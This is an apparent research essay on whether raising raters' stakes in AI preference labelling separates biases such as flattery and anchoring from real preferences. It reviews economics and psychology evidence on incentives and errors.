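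People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so the problem can't be hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs that don't come from observation about what others want or how they go wrong. *Normative assumptions* notes that regret is one possible source, since we tend to treat it as a sign that someone acted against their own preferences.

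*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a developer needs only a handful of such assumptions. Someone labels a few clear examples of bias and adds the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. An algorithm can then make sense of psychology papers and fiction, which contain far more information about what people mean by a preference. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases use much of the same machinery in the brain, and the examples don't generalise beyond the labelled cases.

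Three modest assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. The first is that people want something, which rules out the rater who wants nothing. The second is that they get what they want more often than chance, which rules out the rater who hates everything they do and the reversed pair. The third is that they sometimes make mistakes, which rules out the rater who wants exactly what they do every time. I expect almost everyone would accept all three, but a developer who accepts them still can't tell whether a rater who picks the flattering answer prefers praise or is biased by it.

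*Anchoring vs Taste* shows why this remaining question is hard. A person values a bar of chocolate at £1 or £3, depending in one scenario on a film they have just seen and in the other on whether the bar contains nuts. In both, a single yes-or-no detail changes the valuation by the same amount. We call the film's effect a bias only because we assume the film has no bearing on what the chocolate is worth to them. *Three anchorings* treats the effect of an irrelevant number as clearly a bias, taste as clearly a preference, and attitude as a debatable case in between. Flattery seems closer to attitude than to the other two.

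A stronger test is whether the rater regrets the choice. A developer can tell the rater that the 10 percent claim is a myth and ask whether they stand by their choice. This should work well for factual mistakes. When the influence is the warmth of a condolence letter, the answer may depend on how the developer asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people reported about their own values, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

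Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, and attributing the differences to bias. Like comparing low and high stakes, this works only if people's preferences are the same in both conditions, in this case when they act and when they approve.

### Discarding choices made under bad conditions

Welfare economists face a closely related problem because they want to judge policies by what people choose, even when those choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice situation by the options available and its "ancillary conditions", which are features that may affect the choice but that a planner deciding for the person should ignore, such as the order of the options. One option beats another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The correction therefore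 beats the alternative if a rater picks it at every level of pay, but if the rater switches when the pay changes, neither option beats the other unless there is a good reason to discard one of the choices.

Bernheim and Rangel's preferred reason for treating a choice situation as suspect is that the person misunderstood what they were choosing between. For example, some American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. On this account, a choice made in a suspect situation is a mistake if it contradicts the person's choices in sound situations. The evidence that a situation is suspect comes from outside the choices, and can be as simple as a test of what the person knew or their own statement that they overlooked something.

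This gives a developer a better reason to discard labels than the fact that raters were paid little. The developer could ask each rater whether the user's claim was true, or check whether the answers were on the screen long enough to read, and discard labels that fail. Higher stakes would be useful to the extent that they made these failures rarer, which the developer could measure directly. But suppose a rater has read both answers, knows about the myth, and still switches from the flattering answer to the correction when the pay rises. Neither choice rests on a misunderstanding, so this method gives no reason to discard either.

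Bernheim and Rangel consider other ways of settling such conflicts and find problems with each. The developer could ask the rater which of their two choices to trust, but the rater's answer is another choice that may also depend on the stakes. Going with whatever the rater chooses most often would favour choices made at ordinary stakes, because nearly all labelling happens there, even though people may decide best under a rare condition.

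They identify ancillary conditions by asking whether a feature would keep its meaning if someone else made the decision. This test also separates two kinds of stakes. A bonus for the label is plausibly ancillary, because it belongs to the act of choosing and a user who later reads the answer never receives it. Having to follow a training plan for a month, by contrast, changes what the rater gets from each option, so the rater may not face the same choice at high stakes as at low stakes.

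*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who remove apparent errors from people's choices to recover the true preferences underneath. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this standard objection because they make no claim about underlying preferences. They respect choices because they are choices, and accept that some conflicts between choices will remain. A developer who needs a score for every answer may find those conflicts hard to work with.

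### Learning from people whom the frame does not sway

Goldin and Reck learn more from the same kind of data by making more assumptions. They start with people who would choose the same option under either of two frames. To infer these people's preferences, they assume four things: a person's preference doesn't depend on the frame; which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose; anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option; and the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

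If all four hold, then only people whom the frame doesn't sway ever choose against it, and they reveal the preferences of their group. Let Y₀ be the share choosing an option when the frame discourages it, and Y₁ the share when the frame encourages it. Among people who choose consistently, the share who prefer the option is:

Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

Goldin and Reck apply this to a large American firm that changed its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1 percent joined. When the firm enrolled them automatically, 85.9 percent stayed in. These rates imply that 63.2 percent of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and 77.7 percent of those consistent employees preferred to join. For the employees who followed the default, the answer depends on a further assumption. If they wanted the same as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, about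 71 percent preferred to join. If they were the people with the least to gain from choosing carefully, the estimate drops to 56 percent. Consistent raters may be unusual too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

To learn about people who are only sometimes swayed, Goldin and Reck use the decision quality instrument. Stakes could play this role if they met the following conditions, along with those for the frame:

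| Condition | What it requires of raters | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity | Neither the cue nor the stakes a rater gets is related to how they would choose | Some raters quit when penalties are high |
| Frame separability | The cue doesn't change which answer a rater really prefers | Praise is part of the answer and may add value |
| Consistency principle | Raters who pick the same answer with and without the cue prefer it | They may share a false belief in both cases |
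| Frame monotonicity | The cue never drives a rater away from the answer it favours | Some raters dislike flattery |
| Decision quality monotonicity | Higher stakes make some raters harder to sway and none easier | Pressure can harm judgement |
| Exclusion restriction | Higher stakes don't change which answer a rater really prefers | Pay or consequences may change what raters want |

Randomisation largely satisfies the exogeneity condition. The consistency principle is a more serious problem. A rater who believes the brain myth may pick Answer A with or without its praise, whatever the stakes, and the method would count that choice as a real preference. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their framework corrects only for mistakes that come from a frame the researcher has observed, so a bias that works the same way under every frame is counted as a preference.

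The exclusion restriction is the same as the stability assumption, and stakes are an unusual candidate for an instrument that satisfies it. The instruments that Goldin and Reck suggest mostly make good decisions easier or harder, without giving people a new reason to want one option over the other. In one of their models, a person thinks a choice through only if the gain from choosing well outweighs the effort of thinking. Tripling everything the person could gain would have the same effect as cutting that effort to a third, and would be a good instrument.

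A bonus for matching an expert can lead a careful rater to pick the response they like less. Suppose a rater prefers a warm condolence letter to a cooler one by 1 unit, and the bonus is worth 3 units. The rater thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the expert chose the cooler letter. Picking the cooler letter therefore brings an expected bonus of 2.4 units, compared with 0.6 for the warm one. The difference of 1.8 units outweighs the rater's preference for the warm letter, so the rater picks the cooler one.

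Part of this condition can be tested. Goldin and Reck note that without a frame, the instrument (here, the stakes) shouldn't affect choices. A developer could therefore check whether varying the stakes changes raters' choices between answers that are equally long, equally warm and so on. But their framework has no random noise, and raters' labels do contain noise. If a rater who labels the same pair repeatedly goes from choosing A 60 percent of the time to 70 percent, higher stakes may only have made the rater more reliable. Greater reliability can't explain a drop from 60 to 40 percent that isn't due to chance. Passing the test would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the rater's taste for flattery had stayed the same.

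### Whose judgement counts as correct

Even a developer who could recover each rater's real preferences might not want them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters can have, and what counts as an error depends on the role.

Raters may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the rating job if the applicants agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. In this role, a rater errs by departing from what the designers would have chosen. Even the condolence letter then has a correct rating, and a bonus for matching it is appropriate. It doesn't matter whether the bonus leads raters to suppress their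 own tastes, because nobody was trying to measure those tastes.

Raters may instead provide evidence, and what counts as an error then depends on what the evidence is about. If it is about facts, an error is a false judgement, so a rater who believes the brain myth is wrong even if they would never disown the belief. If it is about what a community thinks, a representative rater's own taste for warmth is not an error, because it is what the developer wants to know. If the developer asks a rater to predict other people's tastes, the rater errs by misjudging those people, however sincere their own preference is.

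Finally, raters may have the authority to decide, like a small legislature that represents the public. Their choice then settles the matter if it is a reasonable reading of the question, even if the developers disagree. Developers who gave less weight to low-stakes labels would be overruling some of these representatives. Evidence that the raters had misunderstood what they were deciding might justify that, but a difference between their choices at low and high stakes would not be enough alone.

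Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each quality a developer wants to train. Raters' judgments should serve as evidence on factual accuracy and as authority on political controversy, while designers may reasonably decide matters of style themselves. Some combinations of roles are self-defeating. For example, raters who are selected or corrected for agreement with the designers lose the independence that would give them authority.

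Many instructions leave it unclear whose standards raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this could mean by company policy, by community standards or in their own view. If flattery has less influence at higher stakes, such as when a bonus is on offer, raters may only have switched from their own views to the company's, in which case they are answering a different question.

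## What higher pay does to errors with a known right answer

When better pay leads a rater to switch answers, it is often unclear whether they corrected a mistake, changed their mind or started answering a different question. Questions with one right answer avoid this problem. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, however much a correct answer pays. The stability assumption is therefore not in doubt, so researchers can separately test the other half of the proposal, that errors fade when people have more to lose.

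Economists and psychologists have tested for decades how higher pay affects errors on tasks with a known right answer, mostly using small sums. Higher pay usually makes people work longer. It slightly reduces slips they could have caught themselves, and does much less to reduce errors that still look right on a second reading.

### A month's income for a right answer

To make large bonuses affordable, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues ran the experiment in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) in Nairobi, with 1,236 university students. The bonus for a right answer was either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's reported monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

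The researchers picked four well-known biases that have an objectively right answer and need only short instructions:

- **Cognitive reflection.** The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat and the ball. The number that springs to mind is 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120.
- **Base-rate neglect.** One percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do about 95 of the 990 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a chance of about 8 in 103, or 7.8 percent, of having cancer. Most people's answers are far too high.
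- **The Wason selection task.** Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown. The student has to check the claim that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The right cards to turn over are the 8 and the brown one, but many people turn over the green one.
- **Anchoring.** This is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students generated a number that depended on the last digit of their phone number and came out near 20 or near 80. They then judged whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate.

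The base-rate neglect task and the card task each had an abstract and a more intuitive version, making six tasks in all. The intuitive version of the cancer question included a diagram and gave counts of women instead of percentages. The intuitive card task was about checking for under-age drinkers in a bar.

Every student first worked for flat pay, answering two questions on one bias without hearing about a bonus. They then answered two questions on a different bias, with 636 students working for the small bonus and 600 for the large one. One of these two questions, picked at random, counted for payment.

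Only the size of the bonus, small or large, was assigned at random. The flat-pay questions always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain any difference between flat pay and a bonus. Enke and colleagues accepted this weakness to have more people in the comparison that interested them most. The laboratory gave everyone in a session the same bonus because its staff worried that students would compare earnings. The analysis treats students rather than sessions as independent, so the margins of error may be somewhat too narrow.

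The large bonus did get the students' attention. They spent 39 percent longer on the questions than students with the small bonus, with increases of between 24 percent (anchoring) and 52 percent (the intuitive cancer and accident questions). The small bonus had added almost nothing to the time they spent for flat pay. But the extra time bought few right answers:

| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (points) | Largest gain the researchers could not rule out (points) |
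|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Card task, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Card task, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the gain in cognitive reflection is statistically significant. The last column is the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

Anchoring is measured differently, by how much an irrelevant number, the anchor, shifts the estimates. Raising the anchor by 10 points raised the average estimate by 4.9 points with the small bonus and by 5.1 points with a bonus a hundred times larger. The researchers could rule out that the larger bonus had reduced this effect by more than about a third.

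This result is a problem for the simplest version of the proposal to raise the stakes, in which a developer treats any influence that survives higher stakes as something people want. That rule would wrongly imply that these students wanted their phone numbers to affect their estimates of how long light takes to reach Jupiter.

Breaking the results down by type of mistake leads to much the same conclusion. On the reflection questions, fewer students gave the impulsive answer when the bonus was large. On the abstract base-rate questions, fewer students ignored the base rate completely with the large bonus than with the small one, though not fewer than with flat pay, and their answers were no closer to the right one on average. Students with higher grades or intelligence test scores didn't reliably respond more to the money.

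### What the experts expected

Before publishing, Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with some training in experimental economics to forecast the results. The forecasters knew how students had performed for flat pay, and the best set of forecasts won $100. On average they expected performance to improve by about 25 percent with the small bonus, and by another 25 percent with the large one. They correctly expected that errors wouldn't disappear, but 56 percent of their forecasts fell outside the confidence interval for the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high.

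Specialists as well as laypeople thus commonly believe that people get things right when it matters, and in this case they overestimated how true that is. A developer who relies on the same belief when interpreting raters' labels would probably make the same mistake.

### Effort only helps people who know what to do

Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found much the same in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), a review of 74 experiments that varied what participants could earn. Changing the pay most often left average performance unchanged, although higher pay often improved judgements that respond to extra effort. Camerer and Hogarth concluded that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives".

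Higher pay did usually reduce the variance in people's results, which is useful to anyone who collects labels because it means fewer careless answers. But when the average stays the same, people have become less noisy without becoming less biased. As the calculations with 101 and 1,001 raters showed, removing noise from biased labels only makes the wrong answer win more reliably.

Camerer and Hogarth explain the pattern by comparing thinking to factory production. Effort is the labour, and cognitive capital, such as knowledge and practised skills, is the machinery. Higher pay can increase effort immediately, but people can't acquire a new skill in the few minutes it takes to answer a question. Pay should therefore help most when people have the skill but aren't making the effort to use it. It should do little if they lack the skill, or if they are already doing their best because the task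 is easy or enjoyable.

Yechiam (2024), in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, quotes the psychologist Richard Larrick, who thinks pay improves performance on clerical and memory tasks, but that few decisions resemble them. The Nairobi results mostly fit this view. A student can catch the bat-and-ball error just by adding 10 and 110. But a student who answers 80 percent to the cancer question can spend another ten minutes on it without noticing a mistake, unless they know how to combine the two kinds of information.

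Within each level of pay, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right, though this is a correlation, and people may spend longer on questions they find hard. Their confidence also barely changed with the bonus. They may have realised that the extra effort wasn't helping, or they may have felt sure from the start and seen little reason to check their answers, even for a month's income. On the reflection questions, their average confidence was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although they got only 39 percent right.

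Raters miss some errors because they read carelessly and others because they share the misunderstanding. If an answer promises six steps but gives five, or contains a sum that doesn't add up, a rater can notice by reading more carefully, so better pay should help. If an answer misinterprets a medical statistic the way most people do, careful reading may only make the rater more convinced by it. For the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, higher pay could have either effect, depending on whether the rater already doubts it.

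### Small gains when researchers pool the experiments

Yechiam thinks economists and psychologists have become too pessimistic about pay. The evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Most of these express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

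In *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, Yechiam and Zeif (2023) combined eight experiments, with 2,836 people in total, that directly compared paid and unpaid participants. Paid participants scored higher on cognitive reflection, with a d of 0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paid participant did better than about 58 percent of the unpaid ones.

The same pair also studied the conjunction fallacy, best known from a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken young woman who cares about social justice. Many people judge it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yechiam reports that across 11 experiments, pay improved answers to such puzzles by a d of 0.19, or 0.24 for the Linda puzzle alone. A d of 0.19 multiplies the odds of a correct answer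 by about 1.4, enough to raise a group from 45 percent correct to about 54 percent. The size of the payment made no detectable difference.

Yechiam compares these gains with those from methylphenidate (Ritalin), which improves healthy adults' performance on cognitive tests by roughly the same amount. The comparison suggests that the effect is worth having but wouldn't make a biased judge unbiased.

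The results for anchoring look more impressive. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled 56 studies in which people put a price on a product after seeing an irrelevant amount of money, the anchor. The correlation between the anchor and the price they gave was 0.31 when nothing was at stake, 0.24 when one randomly selected item counted for real, and 0.16 with full incentives. The anchor therefore accounted for almost 10 percent of the variation in prices without incentives and less than 3 percent with full ones. In Yechiam's reanalysis, the link between incentives and weaker anchoring was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

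The prices people state have no known right answer, since nobody can say what a box of chocolates is worth to someone else. But the anchor is known to be irrelevant, so any effect it has on the price is a mistake. An incentive in pricing studies generally means that participants may have to buy or sell at the price they state, rather than earn a bonus for accuracy as in Nairobi.

Yechiam also lists biases that higher pay doesn't seem to reduce, including people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than others would pay for it. Most of these biases affect choices with no agreed right answer.

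### Why the pooled results and Nairobi differ less than they seem to

Most of the pooled experiments compared no pay with some pay, whereas the randomised part of the Nairobi experiment compared some pay with a hundred times as much. If people take even a few cents as a sign that accuracy matters, low pay may already produce some of the improvement.

Carpenter and Munro (2025), in *Do losses trigger deliberative reasoning?*, tested this first step, from no bonus to a small one, by giving seven cognitive reflection questions to 601 people recruited online. Without a bonus, they got 49.8 percent right. A bonus of 25 cents per correct answer raised this by 4.5 points. In Nairobi, the share of correct answers rose by about 4 points between flat pay and the small bonus, although the order of the questions could have affected that comparison. A small bonus therefore seems to raise scores on this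 test by around four or five points, and the Nairobi students needed a hundredfold increase in the bonus to gain another ten.

A third group in Carpenter and Munro's experiment started with $2.75 and lost 25 cents for each wrong answer. Everyone in the first bonus group also got $1 for taking part, so people with the same number of right answers earned the same under either scheme. Yet the group that could lose money beat the group without a bonus by 9.3 points, about twice the first bonus group's improvement. The threat of losing money also added 5.4 seconds of thinking time per question, compared with 2.4 for gains, though the difference in time between the two bonus groups is less certain once the analysis allows for each person answering seven questions.

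Describing the same money as a possible loss therefore added 4.8 points, slightly more than offering it as a gain had added. So a developer can't measure the stakes in dollars alone, because two groups of raters offered the same money may feel very different amounts of pressure to be right.

The pooled results also depend on which experiments the researchers compare. An earlier meta-analysis by Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2019) covered 110 studies of cognitive reflection and found no effect of pay. It relied mostly on comparing studies that paid participants with other studies that didn't, which can differ in whom they recruit and which questions they ask. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data without the adjustments for other differences between studies and found a d of 0.14. It rose to 0.20 when they removed two studies whose incentives were not strictly monetary.

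An estimate isn't very solid if reasonable choices change it this much. The eight experiments that randomised or otherwise compared pay within a single study are better evidence. The anchoring correlations of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.16 have the same weakness as the 110 studies, because they also come from comparing different studies. For a similar reason, it's unclear whether larger payments do more. Yechiam and Zeif found that the amount mattered in the larger set of reflection studies, but the experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed no such pattern.

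Chance explains much of the remaining disagreement. Yechiam calculates that if the true effect is d = 0.2, an experiment with 100 people has only a 17 percent chance of finding a significant result. A reader who counts significant and non-significant studies would therefore conclude that pay usually does nothing. Even the Nairobi experiment, with 1,236 participants, tested only about 150 students on each bias at each level of bonus, which gives roughly a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

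The Nairobi results clearly exclude an effect of d = 0.2 only on the abstract card task. An effect of that size would mean a gain of about 6 points there, and the researchers could exclude anything above 3. On the abstract base-rate questions it would mean a gain of about 4 points, which is right at the limit of what the data allow. On the other tasks it would mean gains of about 9 points on the reflection questions, 7 on the intuitive base-rate questions and 8 on the intuitive card task. The data easily allow all three, and the first two are close to what the researchers observed. So the Nairobi results and the meta-analyses conflict only over hard, abstract problems, where Camerer and Hogarth's account predicts that higher pay will not reduce errors.

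Publication bias may have inflated the pooled figures, because journals and researchers tend to favour positive results. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, corrected for this in a meta-analysis of 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. One of their models implies that significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The average correlation between pay and performance was 0.046 before correction and about 0.02 after. For laboratory experiments alone it was 0.07, equivalent to a d of about 0.14. Larger rewards did not improve performance more than smaller ones.

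These studies measured school grades, blood donations, games and work output, not biases, so the correction can't be applied directly here. It does give reason to doubt older, higher estimates. Yechiam cites two psychology meta-analyses that found effects of pay on performance of d = 0.60 and 0.34, but Cala and colleagues note that none of the psychology meta-analyses on this question corrected for publication bias. The true effect of ordinary pay on errors like the bat-and-ball one is probably positive, and may well be smaller than 0.2.

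### When pay weakens an anchor

Pay seems to reduce anchoring in some experiments and not at all in others. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2005) proposed that the effect of pay depends on where the anchor comes from. An American guessing when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of independence, realise that this is too early and adjust upwards. Epley and Gilovich found that money made people adjust further from anchors they had come up with themselves, but not from numbers an experimenter gave them.

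Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010) offered a different explanation. People usually know which way to adjust from an anchor they generated themselves, but often don't when an experimenter supplies the number. In that case, someone who thinks harder may decide they have already adjusted too far and move back toward the anchor. In their experiments, money moved people's estimates further from the anchor only when they were sure which way to adjust, regardless of where the anchor came from.

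This could explain the failure of the large bonus in Nairobi. Light takes about 43 minutes to reach Jupiter, but a student who started from 80 and settled on 60 had little way of knowing whether 60 was too high or too low. With a month's income at stake, some of these students would lower their estimate and others would raise it, leaving the average about the same.

A rater who scores answers out of 100 after seeing someone else's score is in a similar position. Length is different, because a rater who knows that long answers tend to get undeserved credit also knows which way to correct, so better pay might help. Developers could pay raters more and also tell them about this tendency. But the developers would then have already decided that the influence of length is an error, and the proposal was supposed to leave that decision to the raters.

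### Decisions outside the laboratory

Biases also occur when professionals and investors have far more to lose than participants in experiments. Enke and colleagues cite studies of anchoring in art auctions and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and of the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a streak makes the opposite outcome more likely) among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. These studies show that errors persist despite high stakes and experience, but not how much higher stakes reduce them, because they don't compare these decisions with the same ones made at low stakes.

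Andersen, Mukherjee and Nielsen (2021), in *Stakes and mistakes*, came closer to such a comparison by using Danish tax and death records. They compared each investor's investments before and after the investor received an inheritance from a parent who died suddenly. The timing of such a death is unrelated to the heir's investment decisions, so the inheritance works somewhat like a random increase in the amount at stake.

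The heirs made slightly fewer apparent mistakes. Local bias, the tendency to hold only local shares, fell from 62 to 59 percent. Investment in mutual funds, which spread risk, rose from 34 to 37 percent, and an index of portfolio concentration fell from 0.62 to 0.59. The inheritance had no effect on the fees people paid for index funds or on the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have gone up and keeping those that have gone down. Financially literate investors responded more than others, but their response was still small.

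Some of these choices may not be errors, since some people may simply like owning shares in companies they know. The clearest error is paying higher fees than necessary for an index fund. Index funds copy a published list of shares, so two funds that follow the same list hold nearly the same things, and paying more for one of them buys very little. This was one of the mistakes that didn't change at all. Many people probably never compare the fees. If so, having more money invested gives them more to lose but doesn't make them notice the loss.

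### When people can ask an AI system

Online raters can often try to earn a bonus by asking a chatbot instead of thinking a question through, but the chatbot's advice may be wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the effect of AI advice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

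In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly:

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with a reminder of the stakes at every question | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
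| Advice shown automatically, with the same reminder | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Money helped people with access to the AI model, closing roughly a third of the gap between them and people without access. In the two experiments with reminders, it had no effect on people without access. The money therefore seems to have worked mainly by making people less willing to follow the model's advice. When they could choose whether to ask for advice, they asked less often, for example on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3.

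Money did much less to restore their willingness to admit ignorance. In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32 percent of the questions when nothing was at stake and 41 percent when money was. People with AI available declined 2 and 8 percent. Wrong advice also made people surer of themselves. In the first experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people on their own and 76 for people who could ask the AI model.

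The sums were tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that larger or reputational stakes might have more effect. The advice was also almost useless for their questions, whereas a rater's chatbot would often be right. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, with an AI assistant that they had secretly set up to give right or wrong answers. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy was 25 points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

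In one of their experiments, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), this made people far more likely to override wrong advice, but a faulty assistant still lowered accuracy. Because the money and the feedback came together, we can't tell how much the money did by itself. The feedback may have mattered more, since it let people discover that the assistant made mistakes. Developers can give raters such feedback only on questions whose answers they already know.

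If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its errors, and collecting more labels won't average those errors out. Comparing labels at low and high pay would remove only part of the chatbot's influence. The rest would look like the raters' own opinion, even though many raters would abandon that opinion if they knew the advice was wrong.

### Which errors shrink and which persist

The sales-tax experiments described earlier are the strongest case for raising the stakes. Buyers know that the tax exists and most can estimate it, so they only need to make the effort to include it. Higher stakes reduce other errors less, often because those errors depend on what people know or notice rather than how hard they try.

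If higher pay reduces a cue's influence on questions with a right answer, that is good evidence that some of the influence was error. If the influence doesn't change, that is weak evidence of anything, because well-established errors have survived a hundredfold increase in the bonus. A developer who finds that flattery sways raters just as much at higher pay can't conclude that they value it, because they may be unable to see what is wrong with the flattering answer.

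| Error | Change in stakes | Effect | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring sales tax | Tax tripled | Weight on the tax rises from 25% to just under 50% | People can work it out but don't bother when it is small |
| Impulsive answers to reflection questions | No pay to some pay | d = 0.21 | The wrong answer is easy to check |
| The same | Bonus multiplied by 100 | About 10 points more correct | The same, with more checking |
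| Conjunction fallacy | No pay to some pay | d = 0.19, whatever the amount | Some people know the rule but don't stop to apply it |
| Anchoring in product prices | No incentive to full incentives | Correlation falls from 0.31 to 0.16 | Unclear, since the figures come from different studies |
| Anchoring in factual estimates | Bonus multiplied by 100 | No significant change | People don't know which way to adjust |
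| Base-rate neglect, abstract | Bonus multiplied by 100 | No significant change; gains above 4 points ruled out | People lack the method |
| Base-rate neglect, intuitive | Bonus multiplied by 100 | 7.5 points more correct, not significant | Counts may make the method easier to find |
| Card task, abstract | Bonus multiplied by 100 | No significant change; gains above 3 points ruled out | The wrong cards still look right after more thought |
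| Card task, intuitive | Bonus multiplied by 100 | 2.8 points more correct, not significant | Most people already get it right |
| Holding only local shares | An inheritance | Falls from 62% to 59% | Habit, or a real taste for familiar companies |
| Paying high index-fund fees | An inheritance | No change | Investors may never compare fees |
| Following wrong AI advice | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | 5 to 7 points more correct | People rely on the advice less, but often don't know the answer themselves |

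## What higher stakes do to choices with no right answer

If raising the stakes leads a rater to pick a different condolence letter, there is no answer key to show which choice was better. Economists have the same problem when they study risk, fairness and generosity, and they have raised the stakes in these studies as much as a thousandfold.

Higher stakes might make people think harder and reveal a preference that carelessness had hidden. They might also discourage answers that people give mainly to look good. In both cases a developer would have reason to trust the high-stakes choice. But higher stakes can also change what people are choosing between, since turning down $4 is a different act from turning down $4,000. A person's low-stakes and high-stakes choices can therefore differ without either being a mistake.

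### Gambles for four dollars and for several hundred

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) offered people ten choices between a safe gamble and a risky one. The safe gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or 10 cents. In the first choice, both gambles had a 1-in-10 chance of paying their better prize. That chance rose by a tenth with each choice, reaching certainty in the tenth. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the safe gamble four times and then switch, so more safe choices mean a stronger dislike of risk.

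One of the ten choices, drawn at random, counted for payment. The researchers then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. Most people made the choices for imaginary large prizes first and then for real ones, and everyone finished with the original small prizes. At 90 times the original level, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. The table shows the average number of safe choices:

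| Prizes multiplied by | Small prizes, before | Large prizes, imaginary | Large prizes, real | Small prizes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (175 people) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 (19 people) | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 (18 people) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

At the highest stakes, 6 of the 18 people took the safe gamble nine times. In the ninth choice, they gave up an expected $136 to avoid a 1-in-10 chance of getting only $9.

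The real large prizes always came after the small ones, and Glenn Harrison and colleagues found that this order affected the result. With prizes ten times larger, people made 6.4 safe choices on average if they had faced the small prizes first and 6.0 if they hadn't. Holt and Laury responded with a 2005 follow-up in which 168 students each saw only one version of the choices. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average from 5.7 to 6.7 safe choices, while multiplying imaginary prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. So the order explains at most part of the original increase.

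The large prizes probably didn't correct a mistake. If people had learned that they were being too reckless, they could have chosen more cautiously when the small prizes returned a few minutes later, but they mostly went back to their earlier choices. Random errors don't explain the change well either. In the first round, only 28 of the 212 people in the first study ever went back to the safe gamble after choosing the risky one, so their small-stakes choices were already fairly orderly.

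A simpler explanation is that people have one fixed attitude to money, which includes a stronger dislike of risk when the sums are larger. Holt and Laury fitted a single formula, with the same parameters and the same amount of noise, to the choices at all four levels of real prizes, and it matched most of the averages closely. Under their estimates, relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how reluctant people are to gamble with a given proportion of a sum, rises from about 0.3 for a $2 prize to 1.2 for a $180 prize.

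Someone can sensibly take a risk with $2 and refuse the same risk with $200. In the log-odds formula, multiplying the prizes changes Δu, the real difference in value between the options, even if the person's tastes stay the same. But a developer who applied the proposal here would treat the two extra safe choices as evidence that people had been wrong about the small gambles.

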